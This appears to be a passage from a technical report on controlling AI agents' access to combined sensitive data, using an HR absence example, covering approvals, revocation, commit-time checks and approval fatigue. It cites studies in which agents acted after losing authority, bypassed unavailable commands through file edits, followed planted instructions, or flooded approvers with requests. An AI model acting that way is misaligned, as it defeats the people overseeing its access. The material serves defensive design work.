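BEN'S HR AGENT ASKS TO COMBINE YOUR DATA WITH ANOTHER SOURCE

For example, an AI agent might need approval from the owner of a team's occupational-health notes to combine them with Chi's leave calendar, in order to explain a rise in absence under the absence policy. The request covers all nine members of Ana's team over the past year. The agent would use the length of each health absence from the notes, without diagnoses, and the dates away from the calendar. It would send Ana, the team's manager, a message that may not be forwarded, saying "Health absences of four weeks or more account for [0 to 100] per cent of the rise." Approval would cover only that message, and access would end at 15:00 at the latest. The request also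 includes the owner's rule that only Hana and Ben may read the notes.

Ana can already see who was away and when. With this message, she may be able to tell who has had a long illness.

IF YOU REFUSE
Ana gets a summary based on the calendar alone.

[ Approve ]     [ Refuse ]
```

Trusted software fills in every line. The sources, fields and recipient come from the frozen requests, and the people covered come from the task grant. The purpose comes from Ben's message and the task template, never from the agent. The rule about the notes repeats the restriction Hana set, as the Cumulative Consent Ledger repeats the user's restriction. The digest covers the whole record, so the agent needs a new approval to add diagnoses or another recipient later.

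Hana has to decide before the agent opens her notes, so there is no summary for her to approve yet. If the agent could write freely afterwards, her approval would not be tied to what Ana receives. The card therefore fixes the sentence except for one number, which can vary within limits, much as an ASU standing permission can leave an amount open. As a result, Ben gets a less informative summary than an agent could write.

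The broker could instead ask Hana again once the agent has written a draft, but the draft would contain data from the calendar, which she isn't allowed to read. The broker would have to hide that part of the text, so she would be signing words she had not seen. Asking her to approve the draft could work only if Chi let her read it, or if one person had access to both sources. When a draft needs approval from several owners, Schrock's format gives their signatures a shared identifier, so that nobody can assemble the set from approvals of separate requests.

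The line about what Ana could work out has the least support in existing systems. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) criticises privacy notices for listing the data a service collects but not what someone could infer from it. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), people who considered inferences about themselves cared mainly about who would receive them, for what purpose, and whether that use matched their expectations. Both papers concern people's own conversations with chatbots, so they only indirectly support a card on which Hana decides about her colleagues' data.

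Whoever writes the combination rule could write this warning in advance, once for attendance data with health data. The broker would then only have to insert Ana's name after checking that she may read the calendar. It would show the same warning whether or not anyone on the team was ill, so the card would reveal nothing about the notes. A prepared warning cannot cover inferences that the rule's writer never thought of. A language model might find more of these, but it can be wrong, and it might need to read the notes. If the broker used a model's suggestions, the card would have to mark them as unverified and show them separately from the facts in the record.

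The card also depends on correct labels. In Mouzouni's first evaluation, the retrieval software labelled files according to its own settings instead of their true source. An agent working for a sales representative received personnel or finance documents in 38 of 47 queries, although every permission check passed. If the health notes were mislabelled in the same way, Hana would never receive a card.

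## What happens to the data after approval

Suppose Hana approves Ben's request at 14:05 and the broker passes the occupational-health notes to his agent. At 14:10 she changes her mind. The broker can cancel the agent's token at once, so the agent cannot read any more of the notes. But what the agent has already read is still in the model's context and may influence anything the agent writes afterwards. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) lists this among the limits of revocation. The host could delete the whole context, but copies may survive in logs or in the agent's memory, and Ana will still know what she has read.

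The broker therefore has to apply the terms of an approval before it releases anything. It can do this at two points, before the notes enter the agent's context and before the summary goes to Ana.

### Closing the exits first

Cloudflare's Agent Access Model, which Silverlock published in August 2026, concentrates on the first of these. A policy lists certain reads as protected. When the agent makes one, a component called the Trust Ratchet removes some of the task's permissions before the agent sees the data, and the task can never regain them.

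Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's settlement report with two ledgers every night and posts a summary for the finance team.

1. At the start, the agent may fetch the report, read the two ledgers, contact the processor's support desk and post a summary in a fixed format. These permissions last ten minutes at most.
2. The agent requests the report. The policy classes it as protected, so the host receives it but keeps it out of the model's context.
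3. The Trust Ratchet removes access to the processor and its support desk, leaving only the ledgers and the summary.
4. Every enforcement point switches to the new rules, discards any decisions it stored under the old ones, and confirms the change. The host cancels or finishes work already under way, and the network controls close or recheck open connections.
5. Once all the confirmations have arrived, the host releases the report to the agent.

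This is why the planted instruction to attach the account history to a support case fails, even though the task was originally allowed to contact support. If a confirmation is missing or late, the agent does not get the report at all. The agent has to wait because it can do several things at once, and an upload that began under the old rules might otherwise still be running when the report arrived.

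A separate program limits what the summary can contain. It accepts only a reconciliation status and numeric totals, stores them, and gives the agent an identifier. The agent posts the summary by submitting that identifier, so it has no text field where it could include an account number.

After reading the notes in Ben's task, the agent could send nothing out except one fixed-format message to Ana. If Chi asked the same agent about her remaining leave, she would have to wait for a separate task, even though the answer needs only the calendar. Silverlock accepts that broad restrictions block harmless work.

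The Agent Access Model is a reference architecture without measurements, so it is still unclear how long the confirmations take and how many ordinary tasks the restrictions would break. Silverlock also acknowledges that data could still leak through a compromised destination or an output format that allows too much.

### Whether approval may widen a running task

Ben's task grant included the notes from the start, so Silverlock allows Hana's approval to release them. Suppose instead that the grant had covered only the calendar, and the agent found halfway through the task that the calendar could not explain the rise in absence. Designers disagree about whether Hana's approval could then add the notes to the running task.

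Step-up authorisation in the Model Context Protocol lets a client add permissions during a task. If a call is refused, the client can obtain a broader token and repeat the call. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that long tasks may need more privileges as new information becomes available.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reply to an email with a named file. The agent's initial plan may leave out the search for that file, and a system that refused every unplanned step would never finish the task. In the paper's design, a refused call becomes a proposal. A reviewer, normally a separate language model, sees the call's exact arguments and can approve a grant for that one task. The agent must then make the call again, and ordinary software checks it against the new grant.

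An agent using Qwen3-max completed 64.3 per cent of harmless AgentDojo tasks with ToolFence and 66.3 per cent without any defence. ToolFence cut the success rate of attacks from 21.2 per cent to zero. CaMeL, a defence that derives its plan from the user's request in advance, also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 43.1 per cent of the tasks with it. The two systems differ in other ways, so step-up may explain only part of the gap in completed tasks. On another benchmark, whose attacks unfold over many steps, 29.4 per cent still succeeded against ToolFence.

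Google's proposal, *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), is the closest to asking Hana. It would let an agent's permissions grow and shrink with its work. In the paper's example, an agent called SalesGenie tries to open a confidential strategy document for a salesperson. The salesperson must first confirm that they intended this, and then ask the team that owns the data for approval. Google's system can also restrict someone's access and later restore it, for example after they pass a further check. The Trust Ratchet would not permit this within a task. The paper sets out a vision and reports no tests.

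Silverlock does not allow an agent's access to be widened during a task. Wider access needs a new task, which must start in a fresh, isolated environment. Data from the old task may enter the new one, but it keeps at least its original classification unless an authorised step lowers it. One benefit is that an auditor can read the task's policy and know the most that the agent could have done. Another reason for the rule is that an agent that asks for more access halfway through may be following instructions planted in something it read, and the approver cannot easily inspect everything it has read.

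The two approaches would treat Ben's request differently:

| | Step-up | New task |
|---|---|---|
| After Hana approves | The agent continues with the notes added | A fresh agent starts with both sources in its grant |
| Earlier work | Stays in the context | Only selected data carries over, with its classification |
| Message to Ana | Stays in free text, as the calendar task allowed | Follows a format chosen for health data |
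| Main cost | Nobody has reviewed the old permissions together with the new one | Someone must have written a suitable template, and the agent repeats some work |

The third row matters most for combined data. A free-text message is reasonable while the agent can read only the calendar, but it could disclose a diagnosis once the notes are in the same context. A step-up design could avoid this by disallowing free-text messages when it adds the notes. The design would still keep the old context, including any planted text.

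Parkinson and colleagues take a middle position. Their agent can gain access during a task, but only temporarily and within limits the owner set beforehand. The system records what kinds of data the session has held. In their example, it blocks an agent that has read private code from publishing anything, even after the agent loses access to the code. They warn that starting a new session doesn't help if it takes in the same sensitive data. Similarly, a new task for Ben would still combine the calendar with the notes, so the broker would still have to ask Hana. Their proposal is a concept paper, and its numbers are only illustrative.

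Other designs also keep an outer limit. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes a ceiling that only a new grant from the user can raise, regardless of any evidence of the agent's competence. In *SkillGuard* (2026), approving an action for a whole session stops repeated approval requests but does not extend the agent's access to new resources. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether a person may move the outer limit while the agent is running.

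Existing products tend to ask for approval during the task. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found this approach in 15 production systems, some of which let one approval cover an entire session. This shows that developers find it convenient, but not that it is safer than starting a new task, and no published test appears to compare the two on the same tasks. For Ben's request, a new task seems the better default, because the agent would lose only a quick read of the calendar. Restarting a day-long coding task would lose much more work.

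### Expiry by clock or by count

An approval needs to specify when it ends as well as what it covers. Agents' credentials are usually given an expiry time, but Parakhin argues that this method is unsuitable for fast agents. After someone withdraws permission, the number of unauthorised actions can reach the agent's speed (v) multiplied by the credential's lifetime (TTL). With a 60-second credential, that is up to 60 actions for a person making one request a second and 6,000 for an agent making 100 a second.

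Parakhin's alternative is a credential that expires after n actions, which caps the number of unauthorised actions at n. A simulation compared this with three other methods, and the table gives the average number of unauthorised actions in two of its scenarios.

| Method | Limit | One fast agent | Ten slower agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify agents of the withdrawal | v × network delay | 500 | 14.9 |
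| Agent checks at intervals | v × (network delay + interval) | 2,400 | 35.3 |
| Expiry by clock | v × TTL | 6,000 | 29.9 |
| Expiry by count | n | 50 | 32.3 |

The fast agent's drop from 6,000 to 50 is the 120-fold reduction mentioned earlier. It mostly confirms the formulas, because the agent acted at a constant rate and the count limit was 50. In the second scenario, the count limit did slightly worse than the time limit. Each agent acted about once every two time steps and held a credential lasting 120 time steps, which allows about 60 actions. The count limit was also 60. A count limit n therefore helps only when it is well below v × TTL. The agents also passed authority to one another, and since the limit applies to each credential separately, a chain of agents can together exceed it.

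Neither method limits the harm that one action can do. A single call could return a whole team's health notes, and Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the most damaging actions within the limit of n. A smaller n reduces the exposure but requires more checks. An agent needs a new credential for 2 per cent of its actions when n = 50, and for 10 per cent when n = 10. A broker that checks every call in effect sets n to 1, which is practical for Ben's task because it makes only a few calls.

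### Checking at the moment of action

Even a check before every call leaves a gap. The broker might confirm Hana's approval, Hana might withdraw it a moment later, and the mail server might then send the summary. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorisation to close this gap. The service that carries out an action must verify its authority in the same indivisible step. At that moment there must be at least one complete justification, which requires that:

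- the approval is still in force and covers exactly this action
- the facts it relied on are still true
- any required earlier steps are complete
- the action is taking a permitted route.

Before releasing a result, the broker must check that a single approval is both still in force and for the current version of the data. Suppose Hana approves a summary of version 7 of the notes. The notes change to version 8, and she approves a summary of that version but later withdraws this second approval. A broker that checks the two conditions separately might release the summary of version 8, because one approval is still in force and one request names the current version. But the remaining approval covers only version 7.

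Real products have had related faults. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories from three agent products, all for faults that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something that the approval had not covered, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen did not show. In the other five, an approval remained valid after a relevant change, such as someone rewriting a script after a person had approved it. Thirteen of the 17 concern a single product, so they don't indicate how common such faults are.

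Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models detect that they have lost authority. Each agent prepared a change to a record, and its instructions allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorised change when the service did not check whether the change was still allowed.

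| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The totals for Claude Fable 5 are lower because its provider refused some requests. Notices worked well for the three strongest models. The status tool helped only agents that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked it after the change in 34 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 12. Agents could not have discovered some changes without a signal, so the first column partly reflects missing information rather than carelessness.

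A better model cannot prevent an unauthorised change if the approval stops being valid after the model's last turn. In tests with LangChain, a widely used agent framework, the model requested a change, a person approved it, the record's owner then altered the record, and the framework carried out the change without rechecking. All 28 such changes went through without valid authority. Adding a check at commit time stopped all 28 in matching runs. The check succeeded by design because it enforced the same rule that the experiment used to judge the outcome.

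Agents could still continue their work after a refusal. In a set of coding tasks, agents lost permission to publish to a live system but had separate permission to publish to a test system. After the service refused the first attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models used the test system in 11 of 12 runs, though their instructions had mentioned this fallback. Similarly, if Hana withdrew her approval, Ben's agent could send Ana a summary based only on the calendar.

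When one service holds the approval and another carries out the action, they cannot easily check both in one step. Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation, a short-lived permission for one exact action, which the second service uses up as it acts. A reservation can remain valid briefly after Hana's withdrawal. In tests with 16 simultaneous requests for different records and reservations lasting 300 milliseconds, at least 99.69 per cent of requests finished. Choosing complete justifications added less than a millisecond on average compared with a simpler check.

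The guarantee doesn't cover information that an agent has already received. Ben's broker must therefore confirm Hana's approval as it passes the notes to the agent, and again as it sends the summary.

### One recipient and one payload

The second release needs the narrowest permission. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent runtime that requires a person's approval before sending sensitive data to certain recipients. Each permission covers one operation by one agent and specifies the recipient, the digest of the exact content, the versions of the sources, their labels and a deadline. The agent can use it once and cannot pass it on. If a message has several recipients, the permission must cover each of them.

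Approval doesn't replace a permission the agent lacks, and it doesn't change the labels on the data. After Ana receives the summary, the notes keep their original restrictions, and a second message needs another approval. The labels also stay on data sent to a sub-agent.

Zhang's system also handles failures partway through. If the mail server stops responding after the runtime has passed on the summary, nobody knows whether Ana received it. The runtime treats the permission as used and doesn't retry automatically, so Ben may have to ask again, but Ana won't receive a second copy by accident. In Zhang's tests, the system allowed no unauthorised effects and made no wrongful refusals, in 119 cases each. These tests show that the software follows its own rules, but they don't measure how well it would suit a company's work.

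Hana's approval cannot include a digest of the final message, because she gives it before the agent reads the notes. Once the agent has supplied the percentage, the broker could check that the message matches the sentence Hana approved, compute the message's digest and issue a permission for that exact text. This is an inference from the designs, and nobody appears to have tested it.

Technical control ends when the message arrives. Zhang does not claim that the system stops a trusted recipient from forwarding data, so the "no forwarding" condition in Hana's approval depends on Ana honouring it.

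### Caches and saved copies

A host may store answers for reuse. Suppose Ben asks privately why absence has risen, and the host stores the full answer. If Ana asks the same question the next day, the host could return Ben's answer without opening either source, so no check on the sources would run. Silverlock calls this kind of reuse an authorisation bug. To prevent it, the host has to store each answer with its labels and compare those labels with the permissions of whoever is asking now.

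Draft documents, spreadsheets and search indexes raise the same problem, and labels that stay with files help there too. Saved copies of the agent itself are easier to overlook. Zhang's runtime can save an agent's state, including its data, and start a new agent from that copy. It compares the saved permissions with the current ones and drops any since revoked. If access to the health notes was revoked, the new agent cannot reopen them, but the saved state may still contain what the first agent read.

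Tallam asks what should happen to results an agent has already derived if someone withdraws access partway through a workflow. No standard answer exists. For Ben's task, the broker could block any summary it has not yet sent, delete the working files, and notify Hana of what Ana has already received. It can delete only the copies it has recorded, so it needs to record each derived file when the agent creates it. Parkinson and colleagues' design depends on this kind of cleanup because they assume the context, memory and caches disappear when a session ends.

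### One agent, several readers

The hardest case is an agent that serves people with different permissions at the same time. Suppose Ben, Ana and Chi share a chat channel with an HR agent. Ben asks about the rise in absence, and the agent reads the health notes. Ana then asks which of her staff are likely to be away next month. The notes are already in the agent's context and would improve its answer.

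Okta, an identity company, describes a similar case in which a finance chief's agent answers a junior analyst in a shared channel and reveals the chief executive's salary. Okta proposes working out which data every member of the channel may read, then giving the agent a credential for only that data before it retrieves anything. In Ben's channel, the agent could then read the calendar but not the notes. Okta sells products for this and gives no test results. It cites four serious vulnerabilities from 2025, but those involved attackers who diverted data or impersonated users, not colleagues reading a shared channel.

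Limiting the agent to permissions that everyone in the channel shares is safe for the people present when it answers, but it makes the agent less useful as the channel grows. One new member without access to the calendar would stop the agent from using it for anyone. New members may also be able to read old messages, so the broker would have to check permissions again whenever the membership changed. The method also does not catch sensitive combinations of sources that everyone may read.

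Silverlock calls this the "multiplayer" problem and does not claim to solve it. The Agent Access Model covers only tasks whose authority the system fixes before they start. A full solution would label every item in the agent's context and compare those labels with the permissions of the person asking, both before data enters the context and before an answer leaves it. The labels would have to survive retrieval, text generation, caching and delivery, and Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that does all of this. Until one exists, the agent can use the notes to answer Ben's question in a separate private task, which keeps them out of the context that Ana and Chi share.

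## How often the broker should ask

Every approval request takes some of Hana's time and affects how carefully she reads the next one. A broker that asks too rarely lets harmful combinations through without review. Asking too often can have the same result because of what security researchers call approval fatigue, where people who receive many requests start approving them without reading.

### How people treat permission prompts

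The largest set of figures comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which long asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent submitted for approval, which suggests that they examine a plan for a whole task more closely than a single command.

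Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own code, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that people become less careful as prompts accumulate.

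The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study did better, rejecting about three-quarters of unsafe requests with the best screen, but half of their requests were unsafe, which gave them a reason to stay alert. Hana's position is closer to that of Anthropic's testers, since nearly all the requests she sees will be proper. Volunteers also rated their workload higher with the best screen (43.0 on a standard scale) than with the short description (27.3), so a more informative card may limit how many requests one person can review well.

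Some users stop reviewing altogether. In 80 of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviews because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. According to the study, repeated approval may reflect habit rather than growing trust. A broker therefore shouldn't treat fifty approvals from Hana as evidence that she would agree to the next request.

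### Repeated login prompts

Attackers already exploit this kind of fatigue in login systems. An attacker with a stolen password keeps triggering login prompts on the owner's phone until the owner approves one. *Implementing Number Matching*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends a partial remedy for organisations that can't yet adopt stronger logins. The user has to type a number from the login screen into the phone, so someone who can't see that screen can't approve the login by accident. Hana doesn't see Ben's screen, but he could read her a number over the phone. That would confirm that he knows about the request, but it would interrupt both of them.

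*DuoLungo* (2026) studied 2,559 people at a Californian university and found that approving a login on a phone took nearly 8 seconds on average. Participants found the system easy to use but annoying. In *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022), more than 95 per cent of participants expected services to notify them about logins, but over 90 per cent did not want a notification for every login. People seem willing to respond when there is a reason to ask. Both studies concern people's own accounts, where the decision is usually obvious, so Hana would need longer to judge a request to combine data.

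### Flooding and fatigue in simulation

Kodathala and colleagues simulated a hostile agent that keeps asking until a simulated approver says yes. The approver had an assumed chance of overlooking each kind of suspicious detail. Without limits on requests, the attack always succeeded. Their gateway, ASU, allows one open request per session and six calls a minute, and blocks the agent after three refusals. These limits reduced the attack's success rate to between 45 and 60 per cent.

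A simple calculation shows why limits help only so much. If an approver wrongly accepts each request with probability p, and the agent gets n independent chances, the probability of at least one wrong approval is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an approver wrongly approves each request with independent probability p = 0.2, and the agent can ask n = 3 times, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. These values are illustrative, but they show that an approver who is right four times out of five gives weak protection against an agent that can ask three times.

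A second simulation assumed that each prompt makes the approver more likely to accept the next. Attacks succeeded in 35 per cent of sessions when the gateway asked about everything and in 62 per cent when it asked about nothing. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, they succeeded in 31 per cent, but 25 of those percentage points came from actions that no longer needed approval. Asking less can therefore mean that approvers accept fewer attacks but more go through without a prompt. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumed level of fatigue, so the simulation doesn't establish a best number of prompts.

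### Measuring how much an agent needs people

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures of how often an agent depends on a person. An intervention is a tool call that fails the system's policy check and so needs human approval. The human-in-the-loop (HITL) load is the total number of interventions on tasks the agent completes:

HITL load = Σ v(τᵢ), summed over completed tasks

Here τᵢ is the sequence of tool calls in task i, and v(τᵢ) is the number of those calls that need approval. The second measure is the task completion rate with at most k interventions per task:

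TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n

where n is the total number of tasks. Suppose an agent attempts five tasks. It completes four of them, with 0, 0, 1 and 3 interventions, and fails the fifth. Its HITL load is 4, its TCR@0 is 40 per cent, its TCR@1 is 60 per cent and its TCR@3 is 80 per cent.

The load leaves out failed tasks because a person would probably stop an agent that kept repeating blocked calls. An agent can reduce its load by completing fewer tasks, so load and task completion need to be read together. Both measures assume that the person approves every request in a harmless task. They measure the demand on people, not how well people decide.

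Kolluri and colleagues used these measures to test PRUDENTIA, an agent built on FIDES. Its planner has access to the labels on the data and the rules for each tool, so it can look for a route that needs no approval. Before it reads hidden data, it must also explain why it needs to. On AgentDojo with the o3-mini model, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1 per cent of tasks without any intervention, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES and 24.3 per cent for a simple agent that requested approval before every consequential action.

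With the o4-mini model, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 interventions across AgentDojo's 97 tasks, while FIDES needed 36.8, or 1.9 times as many. PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 per cent compared with 75.7), but that explains little of the difference, because PRUDENTIA needed about 0.27 interventions per completed task and FIDES about 0.50.

Ben's agent could use the same approach. If it knew that combining the calendar with the health notes required Hana's approval, it could first check whether the calendar alone explained the rise in absence. However, an agent planning to avoid approvals might also find any gaps in the combination rules.

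### Trusting an email and releasing private data

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which means marking it as trusted. Suppose a user asks the agent to work through an emailed to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and it needs ten approvals. If the user endorses the email first, the agent needs only that one intervention.

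PRUDENTIA has no equivalent for releasing a whole piece of private data, because Kolluri and colleagues think the right decision depends on the situation. The user can read the to-do list once and decide whether the agent should follow it, but no single answer covers every use of the health notes. Hana might let her deputy see a detail that Ana should not see, or release a figure for workforce planning that nobody should use in a promotion decision.

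If the user overlooks a planted instruction when endorsing an email, that instruction becomes trusted along with the rest of the email. Endorsement can also weaken the protection of private data. When a call comes from a trusted context, PRUDENTIA lets an agent send data without checking who may read it, and endorsement keeps the context trusted. A broker for combined data should check the recipients every time. Suppose Ana emails Ben ten questions about absence. With that check in place, Ben could endorse the email once so that his agent can work through the questions, but any answer that draws on the health notes would still need Hana's approval. One approval from Hana could cover several answers only if it fixed the sources, fields, purpose and recipient for all of them.

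### Reviewer time for 200 tasks a day

To illustrate with hypothetical figures, suppose a company's agents carry out 200 tasks a day. A broad rule that requires approval for almost any combination of internal sources might apply to 30 per cent of them, or 60 tasks. A narrower rule that requires approval only when sensitive data would reach someone without access to it might apply to 5 per cent, or 10 tasks.

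| Time per request | 60 requests | 10 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 33 seconds | 33 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 2 hours | 20 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 5 hours | 50 minutes |

The first row uses the median decision time for the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study. It probably understates the total, since a few slow decisions can raise the average well above the median. The other rows assume the approver has to look something up or return to interrupted work. If two owners must approve each request, the total time doubles.

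The narrower rule saves time, but it may also miss improper combinations. Suppose the broad rule sends every improper combination to an approver, who catches a share c₁ of them. The narrower rule sends only a share r, but the approver is less tired and catches a share c₂ of those. The narrower rule stops more improper combinations when

r × c₂ > c₁

Among Anthropic's testers, the late rate (c₁) was 5 per cent and the early rate (c₂) was 17 per cent. With those rates, r has to be more than about 29 per cent. If fatigue matters less and the rates are 70 and 76 per cent, r has to be more than about 92 per cent. Nobody has published these rates for approvals of combined data, so a company would have to estimate them from its own requests.

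### Narrower rules

The most useful narrow rules settle a case in advance. The rule for Ben's company allows a combination when every recipient may read both sources and the purpose is managing absence, and it forbids any ranking of employees. People who write their own rules often avoid such firm decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a software background who supervised an agent through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which, such as reading private messages, went beyond its task.

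One group approved every action. A second answered only the requests a model passed on to them. The third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Method | Requests per person | Excess actions blocked (%) | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6 | 142.1 |
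| Model decides when to ask | 10.0 | 53.9 | 120.0 |
| Person's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6 | 128.8 |

People who set their own rules received fewer requests than those asked to approve every action, but they also blocked fewer excess actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead. The other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. When the agent asked to read private messages, 17 of 23 people in this group agreed, compared with 12 of 34 in the group asked about every action. Some of that gap may arise because people who had chosen "never" received no request, but the overall blocking rate was also lower among people who set their own rules.

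Yan compared complete designs, so the study doesn't explain why the group with its own rules did worse. Part of that group also joined after random assignment had ended, and its difference from the model group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The result is still evidence against assuming that fewer requests automatically make people more careful. Hana should decide as many cases as she can when she writes the rule for her notes, and keep "ask" for those that depend on the particular request.

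### Pre-approved task templates

A pre-approved template for Ben's monthly report would reduce the number of requests and still leave the decision to Hana, but a mistake in the template would affect every later report.

Kodathala and colleagues found both effects when they simulated ASU's "allow similar" option against an agent that tried to extend an approval to a new recipient. The option cut the attack's success rate from 20 per cent to zero when the approver was fairly attentive, but raised it from 30 to 70 per cent when the approver was careless, because one careless approval also covered later uses.

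Busy users tend to write broad permissions. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a standing rule that allowed some shell commands, and Anthropic found that many of these rules allowed almost any code to run. Ben should therefore not be able to widen a template himself while he waits for a result. Hana should review each template separately from her queue of ordinary requests.

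### Returning totals instead of records

A broker can also reduce the data involved through data minimisation, which means using or disclosing only what a task needs. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) tested three models on 20 everyday requests and found that 81 to 88 per cent of their tool calls included unnecessary sensitive data. When the prompt told the models to protect privacy, the rate was still 36 to 76 per cent.

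Their software checks each outgoing tool call and removes, generalises, replaces or shortens data that the tool doesn't need. In one example, a user wants the weather near their oncologist, and the agent sends a weather service the name and full address of a cancer hospital. The software replaces them with "New York, NY". It scores the exposure of a call as

PC = Σ S × E × N

For each sensitive item, S is its sensitivity, from 1 to 4, and E is its exposure, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside service with no data agreement. N is 1 if the tool doesn't need the item and 0 if it does. The hospital's name scores 4, and its street address and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. After the replacement, the total is zero.

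On 307 live calls, the software reduced the score by 81.2 to 92.0 per cent, and all the rewritten arguments remained valid for the tools. The models were old, including GPT-4o, so current models may share more or less. The standard detector also recognised only about 43 per cent of direct identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers. The score adds up items separately, which is a more important weakness for combined data. Li and Xu acknowledge that a name and a health condition together reveal more than the sum of the two, so a low score doesn't mean that a combination is safe.

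For Ben's task, the notes service could calculate the number of days lost to illness and return only that total. His agent would never receive a diagnosis, so neither a mistake nor a planted instruction could make it disclose one. But Ana's team has only nine members, and she could still compare the total with the calendar, so Hana would need to approve its release. A rule could release the total for a department of several hundred without asking Hana.

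### Letting a model approve

A model could also answer some of the requests that would otherwise go to a person. In Google's Beyond Zero, as Valente and Zalewski describe it, fixed policies set a minimum level of protection, and an AI reasoning engine then judges whether an action makes sense given the person's job, current work and recent behaviour. The engine can allow the action, deny it or issue a challenge, such as asking for a reason, a touch on a security key or someone's approval. The system does much of the analysis in advance so that it can decide quickly.

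Valente and Zalewski expect the system to make nearly all decisions to cut off a suspicious user's access, with human reviewers handling only a tiny share. They also suggest the engine could eventually drop some challenges when the risk seems low. They give no error rates. Google's *Going Beyond Zero* says industry-wide adoption of continuous authorisation is at an early stage.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to check many of the agent's actions before they run. Anthropic made it the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling old computing jobs when similar ones belonged to other people.

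| Test | Dangerous actions missed (%) | Safe actions blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real excess actions and 10,000 ordinary calls | 17 | 0.4 |
| Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7 | Not measured |
| Anthropic: commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11 | Not measured |
| Ji and colleagues: 160 actions the model checked | 70.3 | 31.9 |
| Ji and colleagues: all 253 actions | 81.0 | 19.8 |

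The model clearly did better on the same dangerous commands, missing 11 per cent while the testers missed 86 per cent. The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their results with that figure, because they made the decisions hard by placing permitted and forbidden targets close together. The result in their last row is worse partly because auto mode did not check edits to files inside the project, and agents used such edits to work around unavailable commands.

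A checker of this design would be a poor substitute for Hana. Auto mode lets an agent read files without a check, and Ben's agent would combine the calendar and the notes by reading them. The checker also doesn't receive the results of tool calls. This protects it from planted text, but it would have to check the message to Ana without access to the notes.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, it might treat a request to clean up proposed code changes as permission to overwrite their history. A model could similarly read Ben's request to explain the absences as permission to use the health notes. Even a perfectly accurate model would lack the authority to release Hana's data unless she had delegated that decision.

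### Keeping the decision with fixed rules

Silverlock contrasts Beyond Zero, which uses a reasoning engine for each authorisation decision, with the Agent Access Model, which sets limits based on the task and the resources already accessed during it. PRUDENTIA also uses fixed checks to decide when to ask for approval. Its models plan the work but can't waive a required approval, even if planted text tells them to.

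Hossain and colleagues tested a gate of this kind with no human approver. It tracks where files came from and applies the user's restrictions without calling a language model. With the gate, the number of attack runs in which two small models carried out unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 and from 58 to 7 out of 120. The models completed only slightly fewer harmless tasks, down from 104 to 100 and from 110 to 106 out of 120. However, the gate depends on complete records. When some were missing and it blocked every uncertain case, completion of harmless tasks fell to 76.7 per cent.

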